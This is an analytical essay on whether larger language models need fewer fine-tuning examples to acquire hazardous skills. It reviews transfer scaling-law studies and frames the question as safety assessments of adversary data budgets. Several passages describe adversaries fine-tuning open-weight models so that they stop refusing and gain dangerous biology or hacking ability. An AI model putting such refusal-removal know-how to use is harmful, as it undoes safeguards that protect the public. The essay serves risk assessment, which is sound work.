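# Model scale and the amount of data needed to fine-tune a hazardous skill

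## What a data budget is and what it means to learn from fewer examples

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it good at one task. Larger language models often need fewer examples than smaller ones to learn the same task this way. This helps a firm that wants a model to sort customer complaints, but it may also help people who want to teach a model a hazardous skill, such as breaking into computer networks or planning work with a dangerous pathogen. Someone who has too few examples to teach the skill to today's models may have enough for the next generation, without collecting any more. How likely that is depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

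### Pretraining, fine-tuning and loss

A language model computes its output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning methods from the AI company Thinking Machines. Developers set most of these numbers through pretraining, in which the model predicts each of tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it.

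The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log₂ *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and one gives zero. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Weeks or months of this training, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to a particular task.

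In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs with good answers, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies problems and a way of scoring attempts. The model writes the attempts itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answer.

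### Why assessors of dangerous capabilities fine-tune models

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure its willingness to answer more than its ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give a clear example from their own company, OpenAI. They tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and, with the necessary hardware, fine-tune them. The released version scored 0.0 on a test of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After further reinforcement learning, the model scored above the human expert baseline. Its gains across their biology tests came partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable.

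Outsiders have less freedom to retrain a model that stays on its developer's servers, but this restriction may not offer protection for long. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones when the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the general reason for this extra work: people can improve a model's performance after training, so a test for danger has to look for the upper limit of that performance. This work is usually called elicitation. Strictly, elicitation means bringing out a skill that a model has but does not show, though some definitions also include teaching it new skills. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, lists fine-tuning as one means of elicitation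 and requires signatories to match what the relevant misusers could do themselves.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers and found reported elicitation measures for only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other five include the makers of Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, which are downloadable and so easiest for outsiders to fine-tune.

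To match an attacker, an assessor needs to know roughly what resources the attacker has. In one safety framework, the developer commits to scaling elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits the framework for this but fairly criticizes it for not specifying those resources. For a skill whose examples are rare, secret or expensive to write, training data matters at least as much as computing power, the resource people think of first.

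### Required data and the available data budget

The required data is the smallest fine-tuning dataset that brings a given model to a stated success level on a given skill. It is a function of three things:

The data budget *D*(model, skill, *p*) is the smallest number of fine-tuning examples of the skill that the model needs to succeed on at least a share *p* of new test problems.

A statement such as "this skill takes 500 examples" is therefore incomplete until it names the model and the success level.

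The number of examples needed can vary greatly with the skill alone. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned one model with 8 billion parameters on 30 ordinary tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples each. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved until the dataset passed some larger size and then rose sharply. The number also depends on the level of success required. Their cost figures imply that an average task took about 1,100 examples to reach 70% of human-level performance and about 3,300 to reach 95%. On two broad examinations, one of them medical, the model stayed below roughly 75% of human level even with 10,000 examples. If a model never reaches the required level, the amount of data it needs is effectively infinite.

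An experiment can only show that a certain dataset was enough. Better-chosen examples or a better training method might achieve the same result with less data, so the measured amount is an upper bound on the true requirement. For the same reason, a failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The available data budget is the amount of suitable training data that a given adversary can gather or produce, which depends on both money and knowledge. The EU code describes one class of attacker by a budget, as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation. That description covers break-ins at the developer and doesn't mention training data, but an assessor could write a similar one for fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who has machine-learning skill, can collect data in the hazardous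 field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but can't build such a model from scratch. They add in a footnote that some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice has, so a well-funded novice may still have a small data budget.

The worry is that the required data falls within an adversary's data budget, either because models come to need less, which is the subject here, or because adversaries find cheaper ways to produce more. One such way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

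### What sample efficiency is, and what resembles it

Sample efficiency is how few training examples a model needs to reach a stated level of performance. It does not measure training computation, which grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens. Suppose a model with ten times the parameters needs a fifth of the examples. Each example takes ten times as much computation, so the larger model uses twice as much in total. It is more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, which would suit an adversary who can rent chips but cannot find examples.

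A model can also memorise the examples without learning the skill. A large model can drive its loss on a hundred training problems close to zero and still fail a new one. The definition above specifies new problems because only problems outside the training set can show whether the model has learned the skill. In their cybersecurity work, Wallace and colleagues trained on high-school, collegiate and uncategorised hacking puzzles and kept the professional ones for the final test.

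A head start is harder to separate out, because it lowers required data all by itself. The following scores are invented.

| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Larger model | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

To reach 50%, the smaller model needs 1,000 examples and the larger one needs 10, a hundredfold difference. But both models gain ten points at every step, and the larger one gets no more out of each example. It needs fewer examples only because it started with a higher score.

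*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) reduces the gap between two ways of fine-tuning to a single number. It takes the range of scores that both learning curves cover, measures how many examples apart the curves are at equal accuracy, and averages the differences. In the table, the shared range runs from 40% to 50%. The gap is 100 examples at the bottom and 990 at the top, so with straight lines between the points, the larger model's advantage is worth 545 examples. This figure doesn't show that the advantage comes entirely from the larger model's higher starting score. Je and Raffel remove the effect of the starting score by rescaling every curve so that the score before fine-tuning counts as 0 and the best attainable score as 1. If the best attainable score is 100%, a thousand examples close 38% of the smaller model's remaining distance and 50% of the larger one's. The larger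 model therefore gains no faster only if gains are measured in percentage points.

Whether a model needs few examples because it has a head start or because it learns faster matters to an assessor, though not to an attacker. A head start shows up in an ordinary test without fine-tuning, and such tests are cheap. But suppose another large model starts at 20%, like the small one, and reaches 50% after ten examples. It needs just as little data to reach 50%, but an assessor would have to fine-tune it to find out. There is some evidence that starting scores are a poor guide to data requirements. Je and Raffel found that tasks with similar accuracy before fine-tuning could differ widely in how much data they needed. However, they compared tasks on one model, so their finding does not show how starting accuracy and data requirements change together as models grow.

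### What counts as one example

So far "example" has stood for any item of training data, but items differ greatly in the training signal they provide. A one-word label with four equally likely values carries at most 2 bits of information. A page of expert reasoning has several hundred tokens, and in supervised fine-tuning every one of them contributes to the loss. A practice problem with an automatic checker gives the model no answer to imitate, only a verdict on each attempt.

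Thinking Machines estimates that supervised learning yields information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the kind of reinforcement learning now common for language models yields about one bit per attempt. When attempts are long, that is roughly a thousand times less information per token. In one of its experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 32 bits per problem.

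Measuring data in bits instead of examples can also mislead. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be very surprising given the bit count. The essay suggests that most of the information in a supervised example concerns wording that has little to do with success at the task, whereas the single bit from a graded attempt concerns only success. On this account, reinforcement learning works only on strong base models, which need to change only a little. The explanation is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment designed to test it.

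Some models also learn more than others from the same practice problem. If a model's attempts all fail or all succeed, it has no difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the trade in such problems for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and heard that buyers want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A small model that falls below such a threshold may learn almost nothing from a collection of a thousand problems, while a larger model may learn a lot from the same collection.

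Examples written by experts also cost more than simple labels, which may take an annotator only seconds. The training firm Mercor pays around 30,000 professionals by the hour to improve AI models, and the top rate in this market is $1,000 an hour, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Barber and Denain report that practice problems with graders mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, plus about $2,400 of computation for each one used in training. At those prices, a thousand problems would cost between $200,000 and $2 million before any training began. These are prices for legal work on the open market, and somebody who wanted problems about weapons could hardly advertise for contractors.

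A count of examples is therefore informative only with a description of the examples. We can compare how many examples two models need when both train on the same data by the same method. We can compare the number a model needs with an adversary's data budget when both count the same kind of example.

### The argument in four premises

With these definitions, the case for concern can be set out in steps:

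1. Required data falls as models scale.
2. It falls for hazardous skills too, and not only for the ordinary tasks on which researchers usually measure it.
3. It drops below some adversary's available data budget before the model has the skill unaided.
4. Assessors can foresee the crossing.

Therefore safety assessments should measure required data, alongside the score of the model as it stands, and should repeat the measurement as models grow.

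The third premise is that an adversary could teach a model the hazardous skill before models acquire it from pretraining alone. If pretraining provides the skill first, the required data is zero, and an ordinary test on a version that does not refuse will find the skill. Measuring required data is worthwhile in the interval when a model fails that test but a few hundred examples would be enough to make it pass. The length of this interval may well differ from skill to skill.

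The argument depends less on the fourth premise than on the others. A reliable forecast would let developers time their tests and prepare safeguards before a release. The first three premises would still give them reason to measure without a forecast, but they would have to measure every substantially stronger model because they could not predict which one would cross the threshold.

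## Effective data transferred: how pretraining multiplies a small dataset

The first premise, that larger models need less data, draws heavily on one experiment with computer code. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much task data would give a model the same benefit as its pretraining, and found a short formula that relates this amount to the model's size and the amount of fine-tuning data. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a particle physics study, credits the 2021 work with showing that pretraining effectively multiplies the fine-tuning dataset.

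Rearranging the formula gives an estimate that, for models pretrained on ordinary text, ten times the parameters cuts the data required about 130-fold. I would treat that as a rough indication at best, and the corresponding figure for models also pretrained on code is not believable.

### Three ways to learn Python

The OpenAI team trained transformers (the neural-network design behind most current language models) to predict Python code. One series of models started from random parameters and trained only on Python. A second series pretrained on web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned on Python. The third pretrained on an equal mix of such text and code in other programming languages, mostly C, Java and JavaScript, before fine-tuning on Python.

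The text contained 24 billion characters, and the Python code, which came from public GitHub repositories, contained 22 billion. The team held back 3% of the Python as a test set and reported every result as the loss on that set. Model size and dataset size each spanned four orders of magnitude, and the team trained each model until further training stopped helping.

To express a loss as an amount of data, the team compared each fine-tuned model with a model of the same size trained from scratch. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 300,000 characters of Python, while the model trained from scratch might need 300 million characters to reach the same loss. The 300 million characters are the total effective data, D_E. Subtracting the fine-tuning data, D_F, gives the effective data transferred, D_T, which is the extra Python the second model needed because it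 had no pretraining.

D_T always compares a pretrained model with a model of the same size trained from scratch. A high D_T therefore doesn't directly show that a large model needs fewer examples than a small one. That conclusion requires an additional assumption, which holds only when data is scarce.

When models were trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python, adding parameters soon stopped lowering their loss. Pretrained models given the same Python kept improving with size, although more slowly than they would have with plenty of data. To define this low-data regime, the team estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to reach 99% of the performance it would get from unlimited Python. They counted anything up to a tenth of that amount as low data. The estimates were noisy, and the team used a looser 95% threshold for the fine-tuned models, which they describe as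 a judgment call.

The team tested whether the measured transfer came from Python already present in the "ordinary text". The larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so the team mixed that much Python into the text. If stray Python had explained the whole effect, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that the original text contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the measured transfer was real.

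Effective data transferred is hard to measure for a rare skill. Showing that a small dataset plus pretraining is equivalent to 300 million characters of data requires training the same model from scratch on roughly 300 million characters. GitHub has plenty of Python, but there is no comparable supply of data for a hazardous skill with a few hundred known examples. An assessor can still compare two pretrained models directly, without training one from scratch.

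### The formula and its coefficients

In the low-data regime, the measurements fit a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and both amounts of data are in characters. The exponent α describes how much D_T grows with more fine-tuning data, and β how much it grows with a larger model. The last two columns below are calculated from the coefficients.

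| Pretraining data | k | α | β | Ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by | Ten times the parameters multiplies D_T by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives a D_T of roughly 142 million characters, or about 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use this same model as their opening example and read a factor of about 1,000 off the plotted losses. The formula gives about half that, which is reasonably close given the wide ranges it covers. The experiment was also weakest on small datasets like this one, because training ended before the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment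 to the parameters, had warmed up to its full value.

The effective data multiplier puts the same relationship as a ratio:

multiplier = (D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ k · N^β / D_F^(1−α)

The approximation works because D_T is much larger than D_F when data is scarce. The multiplier for the 40-million-parameter model drops from about 470 to about 72 with ten times as much Python. It rises to about 1,100 if the model has ten times the parameters and the dataset stays at the original 300,000 characters. A model's multiplier therefore means little without the size of the dataset.

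Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. A model already trained on a lot of C and Java gains less from each additional page of Python, because it has already learned more of what the page contains. They take β to depend only on the model's architecture and the target, since it came out the same for both kinds of pretraining. This is weak evidence, and their fitting method also favoured a common value. They fitted a curve for each dataset size, noticed that the exponents on model size were all about equal, fixed the exponent at 0.38 and then fitted the remaining parameters.

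Model size and fine-tuning data are separate factors in the formula. This implies, though the paper does not draw it out, that ten times the parameters gives 2.4 times the effective data whether the model is fine-tuned on a thousand characters of Python or a million. The learning curves of large and small models are therefore parallel on a logarithmic scale, much like the invented scores in the earlier table. By this measure the larger model starts ahead but doesn't learn faster, so a test before any fine-tuning would reveal much of its advantage.

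### Turning the formula round

An adversary wants to know how few examples will do. Suppose two models, of sizes N₁ and N₂, pretrain on the same kind of data and reach the same D_T. Then

k · D₁^α · N₁^β = k · D₂^α · N₂^β, and so D₂ / D₁ = (N₂ / N₁)^(−β/α)

The constant k cancels, and the required data is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power β/α. For text pretraining, β/α is 0.38/0.18, or about 2.1, so a model ten times larger needs about 130 times less data. Hernandez and colleagues round the exponent to 2 and say that ten times the parameters has about the same effect as a hundred times the data.

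A comment in the LessWrong discussion *openai scaling laws for transfer hernandez et al* quotes the blogger Gwern, who pointed out that a firm with only a thousand data points could now estimate how large a model it needs. Gwern concluded that companies relying on exclusive data to keep competitors out were in trouble. The argument applies just as well to a hazardous skill that has so far been out of reach because data is scarce.

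By this calculation, a model with 400 million parameters would need only 2,300 characters of Python, about a page, to match the 40-million-parameter model given 300,000, and it would use about a thirteenth of the computation. However, the smallest dataset in the experiment had 100,000 tokens, probably around 300,000 characters, so the calculation applies the formula to a dataset more than a hundred times smaller than any tested.

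For models pretrained on text and other code, β/α is 0.38/0.096, or about 4, and the same calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of about 9,000. The larger model would need only 33 characters, or one short line of Python, which could not plausibly replace 300,000 characters of varied code.

Because α is small for these models, removing nine tenths of the fine-tuning data lowers D_T by only a fifth. A tenfold larger model multiplies D_T by 2.4, and cancelling that gain would require removing almost all of the fine-tuning data. D_T depends so little on the number of examples over the measured range that the measurements can't show how few would be enough.

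The estimated reduction is very sensitive to α. If the true value were 0.12 instead of 0.096, the reduction would be about 1,500 times, and at 0.086 it would be about 26,000 times. Hernandez and colleagues list their coefficients without error bars, but Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, suggests what precision to expect. Barnett fitted a law of another form to 750 fine-tuning runs and got standard errors of mostly 0.01 to 0.03 on the exponents. With errors of that size in α, the reduction could be anywhere from about 1,000 times to more than 500,000 times.

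The figure for text pretraining is less sensitive to α. Changing α by 0.03 in either direction gives a reduction of between 65 and 340 times, which is at least the same general size. But small errors in D_T still become large errors in required data, because solving for D_F means raising D_T to the power 1/α, or about 5.6. The twofold gap between the formula and the plotted losses for the 40-million-parameter model becomes a gap of about sixtyfold. This error would cancel in a comparison between two model sizes if the formula were off by the same factor for every model, but nobody has shown that it is.

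### Equal transfer, equal loss and equal skill

The inversion also assumes that two models with the same D_T have the same loss. Hernandez and colleagues suggest an equation that shows when this is reasonable. They take an earlier law for language models trained from scratch and put D_T in the place of the training data:

L ≈ [(N_C / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C / D_T]^α_D

L is the loss, and N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are constants. The N term reflects the limits of the model's size, and the D_T term reflects the shortage of data. When data is scarce, the D_T term is much larger, so the loss depends almost entirely on D_T, and models of different sizes with equal D_T perform about equally well. With more data, the N term matters more, and the larger model does better at the same D_T.

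This makes the inversion seem conservative outside the low-data regime, since the larger model could match the smaller one with even less transferred data. But the formula for D_T also stops holding there, particularly for models pretrained on code. The combined equation is also only a proposal. When the team fitted the earlier law to their from-scratch Python runs, the fit was too poor to build on, though they thought more careful tuning might have fixed it.

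I think the larger gap is between loss and skill. The loss on Python is an average over every token, including brackets, indentation and variable names, so a model can improve it a lot by learning how Python usually looks. But whether a program works may depend on a handful of tokens, and an adversary cares about whether the program, or the laboratory protocol, works.

If we measured transfer by success instead of loss, we might not be able to put a number on the effective data transferred. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports an example from a shape-matching task that differed from anything in pretraining. The pretrained model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and 77.7% after 5,000. An identical model trained from scratch scored 0% at both points. A much larger dataset might have raised that score, but we can't tell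 from these runs how much data would match the effect of pretraining.

### One character of Python

With no fine-tuning data, the formula gives a D_T of zero, which would mean that pretraining contributed nothing. In reality, a pretrained model can predict some Python before it has been fine-tuned on any. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by using one character to approximate having no fine-tuning data.

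They then used the formula to estimate how a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, would perform. If pretrained on text and given a single character of Python, it should do as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. Giving it 300 characters, enough for a few short examples, would multiply that figure by 2.8. With code in the pretraining data, a single character would be equivalent to 4.1 billion, and 300 characters would multiply that by only 1.7.

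The team offered this as a possible reason why large models learn from a few examples in a prompt. GPT-3's scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were 10 to 15 points higher when the prompt contained examples. But the estimate extrapolates to a model two orders of magnitude larger than any in the experiment and a dataset five orders of magnitude smaller, and it treats text in a prompt as fine-tuning data. The team calls it speculative, which seems right. Applying the formula to today's trillion-parameter models would extend the extrapolation by nearly another order of magnitude.

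Replacing half the pretraining text with code multiplied the starting value by about eleven. The team had expected a larger gain and concluded that training on Python itself is far better than training on other programming languages. Still, the model pretrained on code and text needs much less additional Python to reach most targets than a model of the same size pretrained on text alone. A developer could therefore reduce the data required for some skill by changing the pretraining mix, without making the model larger, and a safety assessor who tracked only parameter counts would miss the change.

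### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining sometimes hurt performance when there was enough Python to train on. Models with around a million parameters performed better when trained from scratch than when pretrained once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some small pretrained models never matched their counterparts trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Effective data transferred is negative in such cases, because the pretrained model performs as if it had been trained from scratch on less Python.

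Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They suggest that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state that makes it hard for the model to absorb new information. They also say that better tuning might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently, but they tested neither possibility.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on larger models. Longpre and colleagues compared training 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on one human language with fine-tuning a model already trained on many. Fine-tuning was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The crossover came later for larger models. In their fitted curve, the computation needed to reach it rises as model size to the power 1.65, which implies that a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly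 4.5 times as many tokens to get there. They had no clear hypothesis for why training from scratch overtakes fine-tuning. The multilingual model had also already seen some of each target language, so this is not quite the experiment that Hernandez and colleagues ran.

An adversary with a few hundred or a few thousand examples has far too little data for ossification in this sense to occur. Most legitimate companies will never have enough task data, let alone someone trying to collect material on pathogens. A separate possibility is that very heavy pretraining makes a model harder to tune even on small datasets.

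### Other targets and other languages

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They measured transfer to one target, with one architecture, using training settings that earlier work had tuned for ordinary text. They fine-tuned only with next-token prediction on raw code, and did not know whether the results would apply to supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers or to reinforcement learning, the methods people mostly use to teach a model a skill.

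Another comment in the LessWrong discussion raised a further problem with using code as the target, which is that the models split all their input into tokens with a scheme designed for English. This probably made code unusually hard to learn. It may also have exaggerated the value of pretraining, since learning the scheme takes time and a pretrained model has already done it.

Christina Kim repeated the measurement in 2021 with human languages. Kim pretrained six models, from 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English and then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish and Chinese. English pretraining helped most with German, less with Spanish and least with Chinese. In all three languages, it helped larger models more and helped less as the fine-tuning dataset grew, consistent with the Python formula. The benefit disappeared by about 10 million tokens of fine-tuning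 data for Chinese but lasted until about 100 million for Spanish.

Kim's ranking fits the idea that transfer depends on how similar two languages are, but the experiment had a worse version of the same token problem, because a tokenizer built for English breaks Chinese into far more pieces than necessary. The text for the three languages also came from different sources, and Kim suspected that the largest models needed more pretraining. I would rely only on the direction of the size effect, which was measured in models less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

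de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, removed the token problem by having the model read raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. They pretrained a 65-million-parameter model separately on English, Russian and Chinese, and fine-tuned each version on other languages. With 6 million tokens of fine-tuning data, a token here being one byte, most values of D_T fell between 50 and 100 megabytes. English was worth 121 megabytes for Spanish, 95 for German and 29 for Chinese. Chinese again comes last, although the test sets differ between languages and such comparisons are loose.

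These numbers help check whether the Python coefficients apply elsewhere. For a model of this size with 6 million characters of fine-tuning data, the formula for text pretraining gives a D_T of about 290 million characters. Across their main language pairs, de Souza and colleagues measured values from 26 megabytes (Russian to Chinese) to 175 megabytes (Russian to English). Their models had much less pretraining data, which may account for some of the shortfall. Even so, I wouldn't use one target's k for another. Because they used a single model size, their experiment doesn't test β, the exponent that matters most for the effect of scale.

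Transfer between English and Russian also differed by direction. Pretraining on English gave a model learning Russian the equivalent of 76 megabytes of additional Russian data, less than half of what pretraining on Russian gave a model learning English. Hernandez and colleagues had expected the closeness of two languages to depend on which one the model starts with.

It is less clear what makes one kind of data useful for another. De Souza and colleagues found only weak correlations between D_T and measures of linguistic distance, and argued that much of what transfers is general knowledge not specific to any language. But they had only three source languages, so their statistics had little power, and when they added Portuguese as a source for Spanish, it beat all the others at 164 megabytes. Longpre and colleagues studied 38 languages with much larger models and found that sharing a writing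 system strongly predicted transfer and that belonging to the same language family also helped. They measured transfer by training on two languages at once, so their scores aren't in the same units, but their study is better evidence that similarity matters.

De Souza and colleagues also tested task performance by fine-tuning the models on 6,500 examples of a Portuguese task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model pretrained on Portuguese got 85.0% right, the Russian one 82.0%, the English one 78.6% and the Chinese one 65.6%. The Russian model beat the English one here, although in their loss-based measurements for Spanish, a close relative of Portuguese, pretraining on English had transferred nearly twice as much effective data as pretraining on Russian. One task with 500 test items is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model with more effective data by loss may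 not learn the task best.

Python may be an unrepresentative target. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 64 billion tokens of one programming language plus either the same data again or 64 billion tokens of another language. Most of the seven languages they tested benefited from being paired with another, and Java's loss fell by about a fifth when they added the similar language C#. Python was the exception. Five of the six other languages made its loss slightly worse than repeating the Python data did, and only Java helped. This was joint training with abundant data, where transfer matters little anyway, but the results raise the possibility that a formula fitted to Python understates how much related material helps with other kinds of code.

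Barnett points out that Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of their models but not the amount of pretraining data. Developers usually increase both together. The 2021 formula therefore doesn't show how much of the fall in required fine-tuning data would come from more pretraining data, or whether that fall would eventually stop.

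## The transfer gap: how far the data requirement can fall

Several laws fit the fine-tuning experiments about equally well, but some imply that the required data will keep falling as models improve, and others imply that it will level off. If it keeps falling, any data budget will eventually be large enough, even one of a few dozen examples. If it levels off, an adversary whose budget is below that level will never have enough data, however much models improve.

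Extra pretraining of a fixed-size model seems to reach a floor, at least for some kinds of text. It is much less clear that the floor stays the same as the model gets bigger, and the little evidence available suggests that it falls.

### A law without a floor

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained two series of bilingual models, one on English and German and the other on English and Chinese, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on translation and on summarizing articles, and fitted the law

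L = A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the task and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. X is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, with its own A and α in each case. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes. Solving for D gives the data needed to reach a chosen loss:

D = [A / ((L − E) · X^α)]^(1/β)

For a fixed target, D is proportional to X^(−α/β). This keeps shrinking as X grows and never levels off.

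When fine-tuning adjusts every parameter for English-to-German translation, the model-size exponent α is 0.52 and the data exponent β is 0.15. Their ratio is about 3.5, so doubling the model cuts the required data about 11-fold. If the 1-billion-parameter model trains on 4.5 million sentence pairs, the largest dataset for this task, then under the law the 2-billion model would match it with about 410,000 pairs, the 4-billion model with 37,000 and the 16-billion model with 300.

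The last two figures are extrapolations, because the smallest dataset in this part of the experiment had 100,000 pairs. The datasets covered a 45-fold range, and at this exponent a threefold difference in model size changes the data requirement by that much. Ten times the parameters would cut required data about 2,900-fold here, 270-fold for English to Chinese and 570-fold for summarization. The Python formula gave 130-fold for models pretrained on text. Larger models need less data in all four cases, but the size of the reduction varies widely.

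For this task, loss was also only weakly related to translation quality. Across model sizes, the correlation between perplexity (calculated from the loss) and a translation quality score was −0.18, where −1 would mean that the two always improve together. It was −0.64 or stronger in every other combination that Zhang and colleagues tested. The 11-fold figure may therefore be a poor guide to how many sentence pairs a model needs to translate well.

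Model size helped more than pretraining data on all three tasks. For English to German, the exponent on pretraining data was 0.21, which means ten times the pretraining data would cut the fine-tuning requirement only about 25-fold. But this comparison used only the 1-billion-parameter model, and its pretraining data ranged only from 84 billion to 283 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues also took copies of the model from partway through a single training run, and they acknowledge that separate, finished runs would have been better.

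The team fitted the law to four smaller model sizes and tested it on the 16-billion-parameter models. Some predictions were poor, especially for English to Chinese. The team's explanation is that four sizes are too few to fit a law, and that the 16-billion-parameter English-Chinese model had an unstable pretraining run and came out worse than its size suggested. Parameter count is only a proxy for model quality, so a large model that trained badly may need more examples than the law predicts.

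None of these results cover the amount of data a small adversary would have. The datasets ranged from 8,000 to 25 million examples, and those with 100,000 or fewer were mostly used for prompt tuning and LoRA, which train a small number of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. For English to Chinese with LoRA, β was 0.025, so the number of examples barely affected the loss. Dividing by such a small β implies that ten times the parameters would cut the required data more than a trillionfold, which is meaningless. The Python models pretrained on code had the same problem.

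### The same measurements with a floor

Zhang and colleagues also tried a law that adds the effects of scale and data instead of multiplying them:

L = A · X^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

Under the additive law, the second term remains however large X becomes, so the required data can't fall below (B / (L − E))^(1/β). This law fitted almost as well as the multiplicative one. When the team varied model size, the average error on held-out results for English to German was 0.0048 for the multiplicative law and 0.0079 for the additive law. For English to Chinese, the errors were 0.018 and 0.022. For summarization, the additive law fitted slightly better, with an error of 0.013 against 0.014.

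The team reasonably chose the multiplicative law for predicting losses within its range, but the law is a weak basis for concluding that the data requirement has no floor. Taken literally, it also implies that a large enough model could learn to translate almost perfectly from a single sentence pair, and that a pretrained model fine-tuned on no examples has infinite loss.

### Barnett's transfer gap

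Barnett looked for a floor directly, with a law that contains a constant for it:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and leaves G, the transfer gap. Solving for f gives

f = [(A · p^(−α) + G) / (L − E)]^(1/β)

and with unlimited pretraining this falls to

f_min = [G / (L − E)]^(1/β)

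Every run used the same 2.8-billion-parameter model from the publicly available Pythia series. Barnett took 15 checkpoints, copies saved at different points during pretraining, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets. The law therefore describes the effect of more pretraining on a model of fixed size. Barnett had meant to vary model size too, but found that fitting a law in three variables would cost too much.

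One dataset was an encyclopedia of invented people in a fantasy world, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the output of a simulation. The fitted values for this dataset are A = 284.8, G = 2.570, α = 0.730, β = 0.123 and E = 0.538. To reach a loss 1.2 above E, the model needs about 1,080 units of fine-tuning data after 14,300 pretraining steps and about 570 after 143,000 steps (the end of pretraining). With unlimited pretraining, it would still need about 490.

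The constants make sense only if p counts steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, although the text at one point describes p as a number of tokens. The unit of f is unclear because the text calls it a number of data points, while an appendix lists the same amounts, from 10 to 1,100, as tokens. The estimate of total computation is consistent with tokens, at an average of about 13 passes through the data. But the runs used batches of ten, the size of the smallest dataset, which suggests that each data point is a passage of up to 256 tokens. The floor of 490 could therefore mean 490 tokens, about a page of text, or 490 passages, which could be as long as a book.

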